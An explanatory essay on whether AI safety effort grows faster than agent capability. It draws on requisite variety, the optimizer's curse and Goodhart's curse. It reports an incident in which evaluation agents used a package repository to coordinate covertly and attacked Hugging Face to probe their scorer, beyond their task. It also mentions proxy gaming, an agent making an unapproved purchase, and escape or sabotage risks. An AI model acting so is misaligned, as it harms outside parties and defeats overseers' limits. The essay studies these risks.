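# Does AI Safety Work Grow Harder as General Agents Gain More Ways to Act?

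## The argument and its terms

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task step by step, using the result of each step to choose the next. Most agents today run on a language model that can call tools, such as a web browser or a program that executes code. A more general agent can handle a wider range of tasks, including tasks its designers never had in mind. AI safety work is what people do to keep agents from causing harm, which includes writing down what an agent should do, training it to comply, testing it and restricting what it can reach.

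Some researchers expect AI safety work to grow harder as agents become more general, and to do so faster than the agents improve. They argue that an agent can combine each new tool with all its old ones, that a more capable agent finds plans nobody foresaw, and that people have to state and check what they want across everything the agent could do.

### An office assistant

An office assistant might have four tools, which let it read a user's mail, send mail, browse the web and run code. These make up its *action space*, the set of actions open to an agent at each step. Its *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Part of that rule might be to forward an invoice to the accounts department whenever the amount matches the order. Nobody writes the whole rule down, because training leaves it implicit in the model. The *policy space* is the set of all policies the agent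 could follow, and it is far larger than the action space. If the assistant could distinguish only ten situations and had one action per tool, it would have 4<sup>10</sup> possible policies, a little over a million. A fifth tool would raise that to nearly ten million.

An *affordance* is something an agent can do in its surroundings, such as send an email or write a file. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes affordances from permissions, which are an agent's authorisations to use them. An agent may be able to open and read a social media site without having permission to post, or have permission to post but no way to reach the site. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, uses the term differently, counting an agent's components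 and design as affordances and running code as a capability.

The assistant's four tools are *granted affordances* because its designers meant it to have them. But many websites let a user reset a password by clicking a link in an email, so an assistant that can read mail and browse can get into accounts tied to that address. This is a *discovered affordance*, one the agent finds that its designers did not intend or foresee. The *effective action space* is all the actions and plans an agent can find and carry out, using both kinds of affordance. Two assistants with identical tools can have very different effective action spaces, since a weak one may never discover the password reset.

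The *specification* is everything that conveys to the assistant what people want from it, including rewards during training, rules, examples and written principles. Much of a specification works through a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A manager who wants the mail dealt with might count unread messages, and an assistant can bring that count to zero by archiving everything unopened. Rules also have gaps, and agents do not always follow them. Stix and colleagues cite a case in which a user asked an agent to find the cheapest option for a purchase and the agent bought it, although its developers had trained it to ask before doing anything irreversible.

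*Red-teaming* is the deliberate search for inputs and situations in which a system fails. A red team might send the assistant a message that poses as an order from the user's boss. *Coverage* is the share of situations that could arise in use that the tests have examined. A team that has tried 500 situations knows that number exactly, but it usually has only a vague idea of how many could arise.

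### Counting the combinations

People who call the growth of the action space "combinatorial" are counting the ways an agent can combine its tools. With *n* tools, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of different tools. If the agent uses one tool at each step and can reuse tools, there are *n*<sup>*k*</sup> different sequences of *k* steps.

| Tools | Pairs of tools | Five-step sequences |
|---|---|---|
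| 4 | 6 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,200,000 |

Doubling the number of tools from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs. It multiplies the number of five-step sequences by 32 and the number of ten-step sequences by 1,024. Sequence length matters even more than the number of tools, because each extra step multiplies the count by *n*. If an agent learns to carry a plan through ten steps instead of five with the same 10 tools, the number of possible sequences rises from 100,000 to 10 billion.

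For a real agent, the count is too low in one respect, because it treats "send mail" as a single action, when the assistant could send any text to any address. It is too high in another, because most of the sequences are pointless or amount to the same thing. The 1,024 include reading five messages in a row and browsing five times. The count measures how much there is to search, but we can't work out how much of that is dangerous by counting tools.

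### Failure modes, failure rates and severity

Both supporters and critics of the argument tend to confuse three quantities: the number of failure modes, the failure rate, and severity. A *failure mode* is a distinct way in which an agent can cause harm or miss its purpose. The *failure rate* is the share of runs in which a failure occurs. *Severity* is how much harm a failure does. Any one of these quantities can rise while another falls.

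Suppose the office assistant has three failure modes: it misfiles a message, replies to the wrong person or books the wrong date. Each happens in 2 percent of runs and takes an hour to fix. If no two failures coincide, the failure rate is 6 percent and the expected repair time is 0.06 hours per run. A more capable successor has eleven failure modes, each of which happens in 0.1 percent of runs. Ten of them take an hour to fix, but the eleventh, in which a script written by the assistant wipes a shared drive, takes 500 hours. The failure rate has fallen to 1.1 percent, but the number of failure modes has nearly quadrupled and the expected repair time has risen to 0.51 hours per run. The vendor can truthfully say that the new assistant fails less than a fifth as often, even though its expected repair time per run is more than eight times as long.

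The severity of a failure also depends on where the agent is used. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transliterates archival documents for the military with one in active use in military targeting. They assume only that a malfunction's consequences are likely to be worse in targeting, not that a malfunction is more likely there. So neither a fall in the measured failure rate nor a growing list of failure modes is enough to show whether an agent has become safer.

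### The five premises

With these terms the argument comes to five premises, the last of which is meant to follow from the other four.

1. General capability enlarges the effective action space. A more capable agent can use more tools, join them into longer plans and discover affordances that nobody granted.
2. A larger effective action space makes harm more likely or more severe. Some of the added plans do well by the proxy and badly by what people wanted, and some reach further than anything the agent could do before.
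3. As the space grows, specifications must become more exact and tests more numerous. "Clear my inbox" needs little explanation for an assistant that can only file messages, and a good deal more for one that can also answer them and run code.
4. Work on known failures does not carry over to new ones. A rule against deleting files does nothing about an assistant that overwrites them.
5. So required effort rises faster than capability. *Required effort* here means the safety work needed to keep risk below a fixed level at a given capability.

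Premise 2 contains an "or", and its two halves need different evidence. Failure rates are relevant to the first half, but the second needs some measure of how bad the failures are. Premise 3 joins two claims, and one could be true without the other, since a short specification might be enough for an agent that still needs a vast amount of testing.

The meaning of "faster" in premise 5 depends on how capability is measured, because capability has no natural unit. Suppose capability is the number of tools, and testers have to check every pair. Going from 10 tools to 20 then doubles capability and multiplies the checks by 4.2. If testers need only check each tool by itself, effort doubles too. If one good rule covers all the tools, effort hardly increases. Much of the dispute is over which of these cases is closest to the truth, so the conclusion depends heavily on premise 4. Someone can accept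 that the space grows explosively and still reject the conclusion, provided that work done on old failures also prevents most of the new ones.

The parts of the argument come from different authors. An early version appears on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Under the label "More possibilities, more problems", Arbital's *Context disaster* describes an AI whose preferences lead to a good result while it picks from a narrow range of options. The AI then becomes smarter, or gains more material resources, and picks from a wider range. Its preferences are the same, but the option it now ranks highest is worse for people. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* adds the idea behind premise 4, that an agent barred from one harmful plan will tend to choose the most similar plan that isn't barred.

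Some critics of the alignment field share the concern about enumeration. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. They argue that because nobody can list every use and output of a general-purpose model, nobody can bring one to a final, fully aligned state. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* takes a similar view and recommends stricter controls for systems with more capabilities, which it considers inherently riskier.

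### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The worry is older than AI agents. In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published the law of requisite variety, a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Variety* is the number of distinct states or moves a thing has, or the logarithm of that number. A *regulator* is anything that holds some quantity within limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat holds a room's temperature. In its popular form, the law is that a regulator must have at least as much variety as whatever it regulates. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) illustrates this with a robot that handles four types of screw. If two new types are added, the robot needs enough variety to deal with six situations instead of four.

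Ashby derived the law from a game played on a table of outcomes. One player, the disturbance, picks a row. The regulator sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Assume that no outcome appears twice in the same column, and let the table have nine rows and three columns. The regulator wants as few different outcomes as possible. At best it can force the same outcome in three of the rows, using a different column each time. In a fourth row it has to go back to a column it has already used, and since nothing in that column repeats, a new outcome appears. Over all nine rows there must be at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes, however well the regulator plays. In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction:

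V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

When the law of requisite variety is applied to AI, the agent's behaviour is the source of disturbance, and the people with their rules, tests and interventions are the regulator. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists requisite variety as one of four things anyone needs to be in control. It holds that the law concerns what a system will do in operation, rather than what it can do. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard is no help if its settings never let it run at full power, and by the same reasoning an oversight team gains nothing from tests it never runs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue against relying on a single audit, because an audit acts once while a fleet of agents keeps producing new behaviour. The paper presents this as a qualitative application, not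 a proof.

That caution is in order, because the popular form of the law is too strong. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* includes a further term, K, for buffering, meaning anything that absorbs disturbances without a matching response:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator) − K

In the game, buffering corresponds to outcomes that repeat within a column. The site's example is a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, yet still finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. The office assistant is a cruder example. If its user has a switch that halts it before it acts, using the switch has the same outcome whichever of the 1,024 sequences the assistant was about to begin, because nothing happens. This one response handles all the sequences, but it also stops the assistant from doing any work.

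The inequality also suggests the main response to the argument. If the regulator cannot gain variety fast enough, people can reduce the variety of what it regulates. Stix and colleagues advise checking whether the task requires each affordance and cutting permissions to the minimum, a rule that computer security calls least privilege. *Nearest unblocked strategy* similarly favors agents that work inside a set of approved strategies over agents that may do anything not yet forbidden. An office assistant that keeps only its two mail tools has one pair of tools instead of six, and 32 possible five-step sequences instead of 1,024. It also can no longer look up a train time or add up expenses. Stix and colleagues name this loss of usefulness as a main difficulty for their proposal, and they expect economic and strategic pressure to widen agents' affordances as the agents grow more capable.

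## How general capability widens what an agent can do

An agent's effective action space can grow in four ways as it becomes more capable. People give it more tools because it has become useful. It finds new uses for the tools it already has. It carries plans through more steps. It works with other agents and can use what they have found. Developers decide directly which tools to grant, but they have much less control over what an agent works out for itself, so it matters which of these processes expands the action space most.

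Ryan Greenblatt's breakdown in Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* cuts the subject up differently. He gives three reasons why risk rises with capability:

- More capable systems are more likely to be badly misaligned without anyone noticing, because they can do more reasoning that people can't read.
- People use them more and give them greater affordances.
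- They are better at gaining power or causing damage, whether by quietly sabotaging safety research or by escaping their developers' control.

When people use an agent more heavily and give it wider access, they grant it more ways to act. An agent skilled at gaining power expands what it can do even if nobody grants it anything. The chance of misalignment concerns what an agent is disposed to do, so it could rise even if the agent's options stayed the same.

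Greenblatt expects risk to climb steeply as AI speeds up AI research. He guesses that AI able to triple the pace of that research would, with basically no countermeasures, pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of an AI takeover. He puts the figure at about 5 percent for a tenfold speed-up and 25 percent for AI that can just about automate the research entirely. He calls these numbers very uncertain. They also combine all three mechanisms, so we can't infer from them how much of the rise comes from a larger action space.

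### The tools people grant

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, catalogued 177,436 public tools built on the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to outside software. There were about 4,900 such tools in January 2025, so the number grew 36-fold in roughly a year. Tools that change something, for example by sending an email or editing a file, rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026, and most of the other tools only read data.

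Counting tools probably understates how much more agents can do, because a single general-purpose tool, such as one that controls a web browser, lets an agent do much of what a person can do online. General-purpose tools rose from 41 to 50 percent of downloads over the period. Agents also help make new tools. The share of newly published tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026.

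Capability does not explain all of this growth. The protocol only appeared in November 2024, so part of it comes from developers adopting a new standard. Download counts also don't measure how often tools are used, and no agent has all 177,000 tools at once. The total is a lower bound, though, because Stein could not count the tools that companies build for themselves.

A tool also matters more if the agent can use it without asking for approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops, a period it calls a turn. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions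 of experience did so in more than 40 percent.

Turn lengths rose smoothly rather than jumping with each model release, which suggests that better models were not the whole explanation. Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Growing trust is one likely reason for the rise. Tiredness may be another, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who approve so many requests that they stop reading them. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent, so they had not just stopped watching.

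Most agents still work under fairly tight limits. In a survey of practitioners that Stein cites, 68 percent restricted their agents, typically to at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Anthropic estimated that 80 percent of the tool calls it sampled from outside developers came from agents with at least one safeguard, and that only 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible. These estimates cover only Anthropic's models, and Claude did the classifying. Together, the two studies suggest that the affordances agents are given follow capability, but loosely and with a delay.

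### New uses for the same tools

The best-known demonstration that agents can discover affordances is a game of hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019) describes two teams of agents that OpenAI trained in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders had to stay out of the seekers' sight, and neither team was rewarded for touching the objects. The agents still went through six phases of strategy, in which hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls.

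Later the seekers learned "box surfing", in which a seeker climbed onto a box and rode it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents move with a box even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders then learned to lock every box in place before they started building. OpenAI said it had not known that its environment supported some of these strategies.

The agents had the same basic actions at the end of training as at the beginning, so the new strategies came entirely from combining them in better ways. But they were not general agents. They played one game a huge number of times against opponents that kept blocking whatever had worked before. The experiment is good evidence that a small, fixed set of actions can contain affordances its designers don't know about, but weaker evidence that general capability uncovers them.

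### Longer plans

The usual measure of how far an agent can carry a plan is its time horizon, the length of task, in the time a human would need, that the agent completes half the time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the standard estimates and put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum analysis of METR's figures, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027. Horizons are also becoming harder to measure. When METR (2026) updated its test suite, relatively few of the tasks were still too hard for the latest models.

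Small gains in reliability at each step let an agent complete much longer plans. Suppose a plan fails if any step fails, and that steps fail independently. To finish a ten-step plan half the time, an agent has to get each step right 93.3 percent of the time. For a hundred-step plan, it needs 99.3 percent. An improvement of six percentage points per step therefore lets the agent finish plans ten times as long at the same success rate. Two agents with these reliabilities might have the same tools, but the less reliable one would finish a hundred-step plan only about once in a thousand attempts. Real agents can also notice and repair mistakes, which lets them complete even longer plans.

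### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI found a new use for an old tool, persisted for a long time, and cooperated with each other. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a piece of test software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The agents were granted one affordance, access to a package repository, so that they could install the software they needed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents that were supposed to work alone discovered another affordance when they used the repository as a message board. Many of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

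METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt helped to carry out, reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority took part.

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many of them had tasks that could not be done as set. OpenAI's models had never solved any of 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The agents had quickly found a way to produce the right strings by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. METR concluded from their written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's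 version of the scorer did not check how the strings were produced, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Cooperation seems to have helped the agents a good deal. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others. The agents also got in each other's way, and they never found a general method of fooling the scorer during the period studied.

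Sharing matters because it lets many agents use a discovery that few would make alone. If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1 percent chance of finding some unintended use for a tool, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63 percent. If the agents can talk, all 1,000 then gain the option, not just the one that found it. On the OpenAI board, more than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message.

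It is less clear that greater capability caused the incident. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI describes as comparable in scale. Persistence was a large factor. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and the ones that drove the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning effort. OpenAI also believes that the agents' habit of contacting each other spread from training runs in which it had let agents cooperate. This fits premise 1, but it suggests that what an agent discovers depends as much on its training as on its general ability.

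The investigators reported several limits to their work. They spent six days at OpenAI and looked almost entirely at events between 7 and 13 July. Their scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems and the quality of its safeguards. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and expected that there were more. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They cautioned that without further experiments it is hard to know how difficult the group's milestones were. OpenAI has since restricted what its agents can reach.

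### Tic-tac-toe, chess and a real room

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, developed a vocabulary for surprises of this kind. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its search space is too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and that its known rules don't let people put firm limits on what could happen.

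Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Its nine squares can be filled in at most 362,880 orders, and people can work out perfect play. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that even a perfect player can only draw against someone who knows the basic strategies.

Chess is different because nobody can search all of it, even if we imagine that nothing exists except the board and two players and that the rules are laws of physics. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. But the rules still set firm limits. A bishop never leaves its colour, and no move affects anything off the board. Chess of this kind meets the condition about search but not the one about limits, and Yudkowsky's *Logical game* does not count it as rich.

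A chess game in a real room meets both conditions. A player can bribe or drug the opponent, or rearrange the pieces while the opponent looks away. *Rich domain* ranks even tic-tac-toe in the real world as richer than Go confined to the board.

An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* when people can't foresee all the strategies it might use. In the strong form, the agent uses facts that people don't know, so they wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's example is an 11th-century householder looking at a sketch of an air conditioner. The message board was a much milder case, since engineers could understand it once they knew about it. It was closer to the chess player who moves the pieces. The repository looked like a narrow domain for installing software, but it allowed more than that.

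An agent can surprise people without being smarter than they are. It can be less competent overall and still search a part of the space of possible plans that people handle badly, as the box-surfing seekers did. So whether an agent finds plans that people didn't foresee depends on how rich its environment is as well as on how capable it is.

### Are better agents harder to predict?

A more ambitious argument, circulated on AI safety forums, is that intelligence itself makes agents unpredictable. An agent needs a good model of the world to act well in many circumstances, and a more intelligent agent has a better one. It uses that model to estimate which policy will achieve the most, so predicting its actions requires reproducing the model. A less intelligent observer can't do this because its own model is worse by definition. If making an agent safe requires predicting what it will do, safety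 gets harder as intelligence rises.

This argument applies to exact prediction in every situation, which is more than anyone needs. A weak player can't predict Deep Blue's next move but can be quite sure of losing. Competence can even make behaviour easier to predict. A child who is bad at arithmetic could give almost any answer to 17 × 24, while a good student will say 408. People can also predict what an AI agent will do by testing a copy of it, without understanding its model, but only if the test resembles the real situation. The argument is strongest where there are many good plans to choose from, or where nobody is sure what the agent is aiming at.

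There is some experimental evidence on a related question, which is whether failures become more erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks repeatedly, usually at least 30 times each. They split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which doesn't. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

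incoherence = variance / (bias<sup>2</sup> + variance)

The models' failures on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Model size had a mixed effect. In one model family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were no more coherent or somewhat less so, though that trend was noisy.

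Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes steadier. If the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and the incoherent share rises from 50 to 70 percent, the variance falls from 0.20 to 0.14. The larger models did make fewer errors overall. A model can also be repeatable but hard to predict, since one that makes the same astonishing move in every run has no variance. Hägele and colleagues do support the claim that failures are harder to anticipate on long, difficult tasks. But they point to randomness as the cause, and the forum argument depends on the cause being a superior model of the world.

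### Wider options and narrower behaviour

One objection to premise 1 is that competent agents don't use most of their options. A strong chess player knows more ways to play than a beginner but seriously considers fewer of them. If training makes an agent concentrate on a few good actions, its behaviour may become less varied even as it gains options.

Researchers who train language models measure this concentration with *entropy*. If a model chooses option *i* with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub>, its entropy is

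H = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

With natural logarithms, exp(H) works as an effective number of options. It is 10 for a model that spreads its choices evenly over ten options and 1 for a model that always picks the same one. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that entropy generally falls as training converges, which limits the variety of reasoning a model produces. *No Free Lunch* (2025) reports that performance rises as entropy falls during training on problems with checkable answers, and cites an empirical formula for the relationship:

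R = −*a* exp(H) + *b*

Here R is performance, and *a* and *b* are constants. Taken literally, the formula implies that the model loses *a* points for each extra effective option and reaches its best score, *b* − *a*, when only one is left.

However, this relationship does not always hold. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models could keep improving without losing entropy, and that the link between performance and entropy depended heavily on the task. These studies also measure how a model chooses its next piece of text, mostly on reasoning problems. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation has no entropy, but it can still do something different in each of a million situations.

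An option that an agent rarely uses still belongs to its effective action space. The objection therefore applies to premise 2, not premise 1, because the harm depends on which actions the agent settles on. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. During the incident itself, however, agents converged on the attack. Of 533 agents that METR identified as active on the board when it began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

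## Choosing from more options with an imperfect measure of value

An agent that gains options does more harm only if it chooses worse ones, so premise 2 depends on how the agent chooses. The simplest assumption is that it scores every option with a proxy for value and takes the highest-scoring one. Some scores will be too high and some too low. Decision analysts have studied this situation in business decisions, and their result is a natural place to start testing premise 2.

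### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who estimate the value of several alternatives and pick the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average).

The proof is short. Let μ<sub>*i*</sub> be the true value of option *i* and V<sub>*i*</sub> the estimate of it. Call the option that is really best *b*, and the option with the highest estimate *c*. The estimate for *c* is at least as high as the estimate for *b*, because otherwise *c* would not have won. The estimate for *b* is right on average, and no option is truly better than *b*. Therefore

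E[V<sub>*c*</sub>] ≥ E[V<sub>*b*</sub>] = μ<sub>*b*</sub> ≥ E[μ<sub>*c*</sub>]

and the winner's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. An option can reach the top of the list by being good or by being overrated, and picking the top option selects for both.

The effect is easiest to see when the options are all equally good, since the winner then owes its place entirely to error. Smith and Winkler's example has three options with a true value of zero and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With more options it is higher:

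| Equally good options | Expected overestimate of the winner | √(2 ln *n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The last column uses a standard approximation for the overestimate, σ√(2 ln *n*), where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The approximation is somewhat too high but gets closer as *n* grows.

This is very slow growth. Going from ten options to a million multiplies the list by 100,000 and the overestimate by about three. The slowness matters for the combinatorial argument, because an agent with *n* tools has *n*<sup>*k*</sup> plans of *k* steps, and the logarithm turns that exponent into a factor:

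σ√(2 ln *n*<sup>*k*</sup>) = σ√(2*k* ln *n*)

If an agent with 10 tools moves from five-step plans to ten-step plans, its overestimate rises from about 4.8 to 6.8 standard deviations under this approximation, an increase of only about 40 percent. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the calculation treats the errors as independent. Plans that differ in one trivial step will share most of their errors, so billions of possible plans may amount to far fewer separate chances to be wrong.

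### Disappointment without harm

A more basic objection to using the curse as an argument about safety is that Smith and Winkler proved only that the chosen option will be worse than it looked, not that it will be worse than what the agent would have got without optimising. Someone who expects a superb holiday and has a very good one is disappointed, but has no reason to wish they had picked a destination at random.

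Smith and Winkler's three-option example illustrates the objection when the options differ in true value. Their 2007 correction, which fixed an error in the original simulation, gives figures for equally spaced true values. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the errors, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for a random choice. At a spacing of three standard deviations, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

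More options can also improve the agent's choices. Suppose the options' true values and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one. On average, half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is then real value, and the other half is error. The highest-scoring of ten options has an expected true value 1.1 above the mean, compared with 3.4 for the highest-scoring of a million. The expected gap between the chosen option's score and its true value also more than triples, but since the true value keeps rising, this agent should have as many options as possible.

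The exact condition for harm is easy to state. Let *w*<sub>*i*</sub> be the number of times more often the agent picks option *i* than a random choice among the options would. The average of *w* is one, so the difference between optimising and choosing at random is a covariance:

E[μ of the agent's choice] − E[μ of a random choice] = Cov(*w*, μ)

Optimising a proxy gives worse results than choosing at random only when it leads the agent to choose options that are worse than average. This can happen when the proxy measures bad options less accurately than good ones, but not when its errors are of the same size and kind for every option, since better options then win more often.

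### Goodhart's curse

In Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky claims that a powerful agent optimising a proxy for what people want will tend to find the options that the proxy overrates most. This requires no ill will, because unusually high scores tend to belong to those options. Yudkowsky coined the name by combining the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, which is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its common form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, and the number of lines then became an even worse guide to how much useful work they had done.

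In the example, an agent chooses among ten actions using unbiased estimates of their value. Five actions are good, each with a true value of 10, and the estimates for these have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are bad, each with a true value of −20, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 100.

The highest-scoring good action will score about 12. Each bad action has about a 63 percent chance of scoring below 12, so the chance that all five do is 0.63<sup>5</sup>, or about 10 percent. The agent therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten. The chosen action's score averages about 99, but its true value averages −17. An agent that picked at random would get an average true value of −5.

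The number of options makes a great difference here, even if the mixture of good and bad stays the same:

| Options | Chance that a bad one wins | Average true value of the winner | Average for a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 good, 1 bad | 38% | −1.5 | −5 |
| 5 good, 5 bad | 90% | −17.1 | −5 |
| 20 good, 20 bad | over 99.9% | −20.0 | −5 |

With one option of each kind, the agent does better by using its estimates than by choosing at random, but with five of each, it does much worse. This illustrates premise 2. The effect requires only that the bad options are the uncertain ones, and it occurs even if the agent's errors and the share of bad options don't grow.

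Whether they are is an empirical question, but there is some reason to expect it. People calibrate a proxy on situations they know. The office assistant's designers may have checked that users with few unread messages are satisfied, but only among users who read their mail. They have no such evidence about plans that involve archiving everything or resetting passwords. The proxy is therefore least reliable for strange plans, and a strange plan for running someone's office is more likely to be bad than good.

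Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy, which is to pull every estimate towards a prior expectation, and to pull harder the noisier it is. In the simplest case the agent expects true values to average *m*, with standard deviation τ. It then replaces an estimate V, whose error has standard deviation σ, with

*m* + (V − *m*) × τ<sup>2</sup> / (τ<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>)

In Yudkowsky's example, the true values average −5 with a standard deviation of 15. A bad action that scores 100 drops to about −3 after the adjustment, while a good action that scores 12 stays at nearly 12 and is chosen. If all the errors are the same size, the formula shrinks every estimate by the same proportion and the ranking doesn't change. The decision maker avoids the disappointment but makes the same choice, so the curse alone does no harm.

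The remedy works if the agent knows which of its estimates are noisy. Arbital objects that the prior and the error sizes are themselves estimates, and that a search over a very wide space would find the places where they are wrong. If the agent wrongly assumed an error of 2 for a bad action with a score of 100, the action would keep that score. The objection is fair, but it is weaker for an agent that has tested its error estimates than for one that has guessed them. Arbital also concedes that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. It credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample in which two normal variables are positively correlated, so picking the highest value of one is the best way to get a high value of the other.

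### Errors with heavy tails

The optimizer's curse grows slowly when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors are then extremely rare. Some other distributions have *heavy tails*, meaning the chance of an error larger than *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* increases. City sizes and financial returns roughly follow such distributions.

When the chance of an error exceeding *x* falls off like 1/*x*<sup>3</sup>, the expected overestimate grows faster with the number of options than it does with normal errors, even if the standard deviation is still one. The highest-scoring of ten equally good options is overestimated by 1.7 on average, close to the figure for normal errors. The average rises to 13.9 with 1,000 options and about 155 with a million, compared with 4.86 for a million options with normal errors. The overestimate grows roughly as the cube root of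 the number of options, rather than as the square root of its logarithm, so each thousandfold increase in options multiplies it by about ten.

Heavy-tailed errors also change what a high score means. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed with standard deviation one, a score of 10 most likely comes from a true value of about 5 and an error of about 5. If the error instead exceeds 10 once in a thousand times, a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a large error on an ordinary option, because a true value above 5 occurs only about three times in ten million.

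Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). In their model, an option's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the agent picks at random from the options that score above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's, the expected true value of the agent's pick approaches the average over all options as the threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently light and the true value has no upper bound, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

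"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, because the agent ends up no better or worse off than if it had not optimised. How bad that is depends on the options it was choosing from. A typical answer from a competent language model is fine, but a typical program among all those the agent could run is useless, and a few destroy data.

Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a language model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing outputs that the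 reward model scores accurately.

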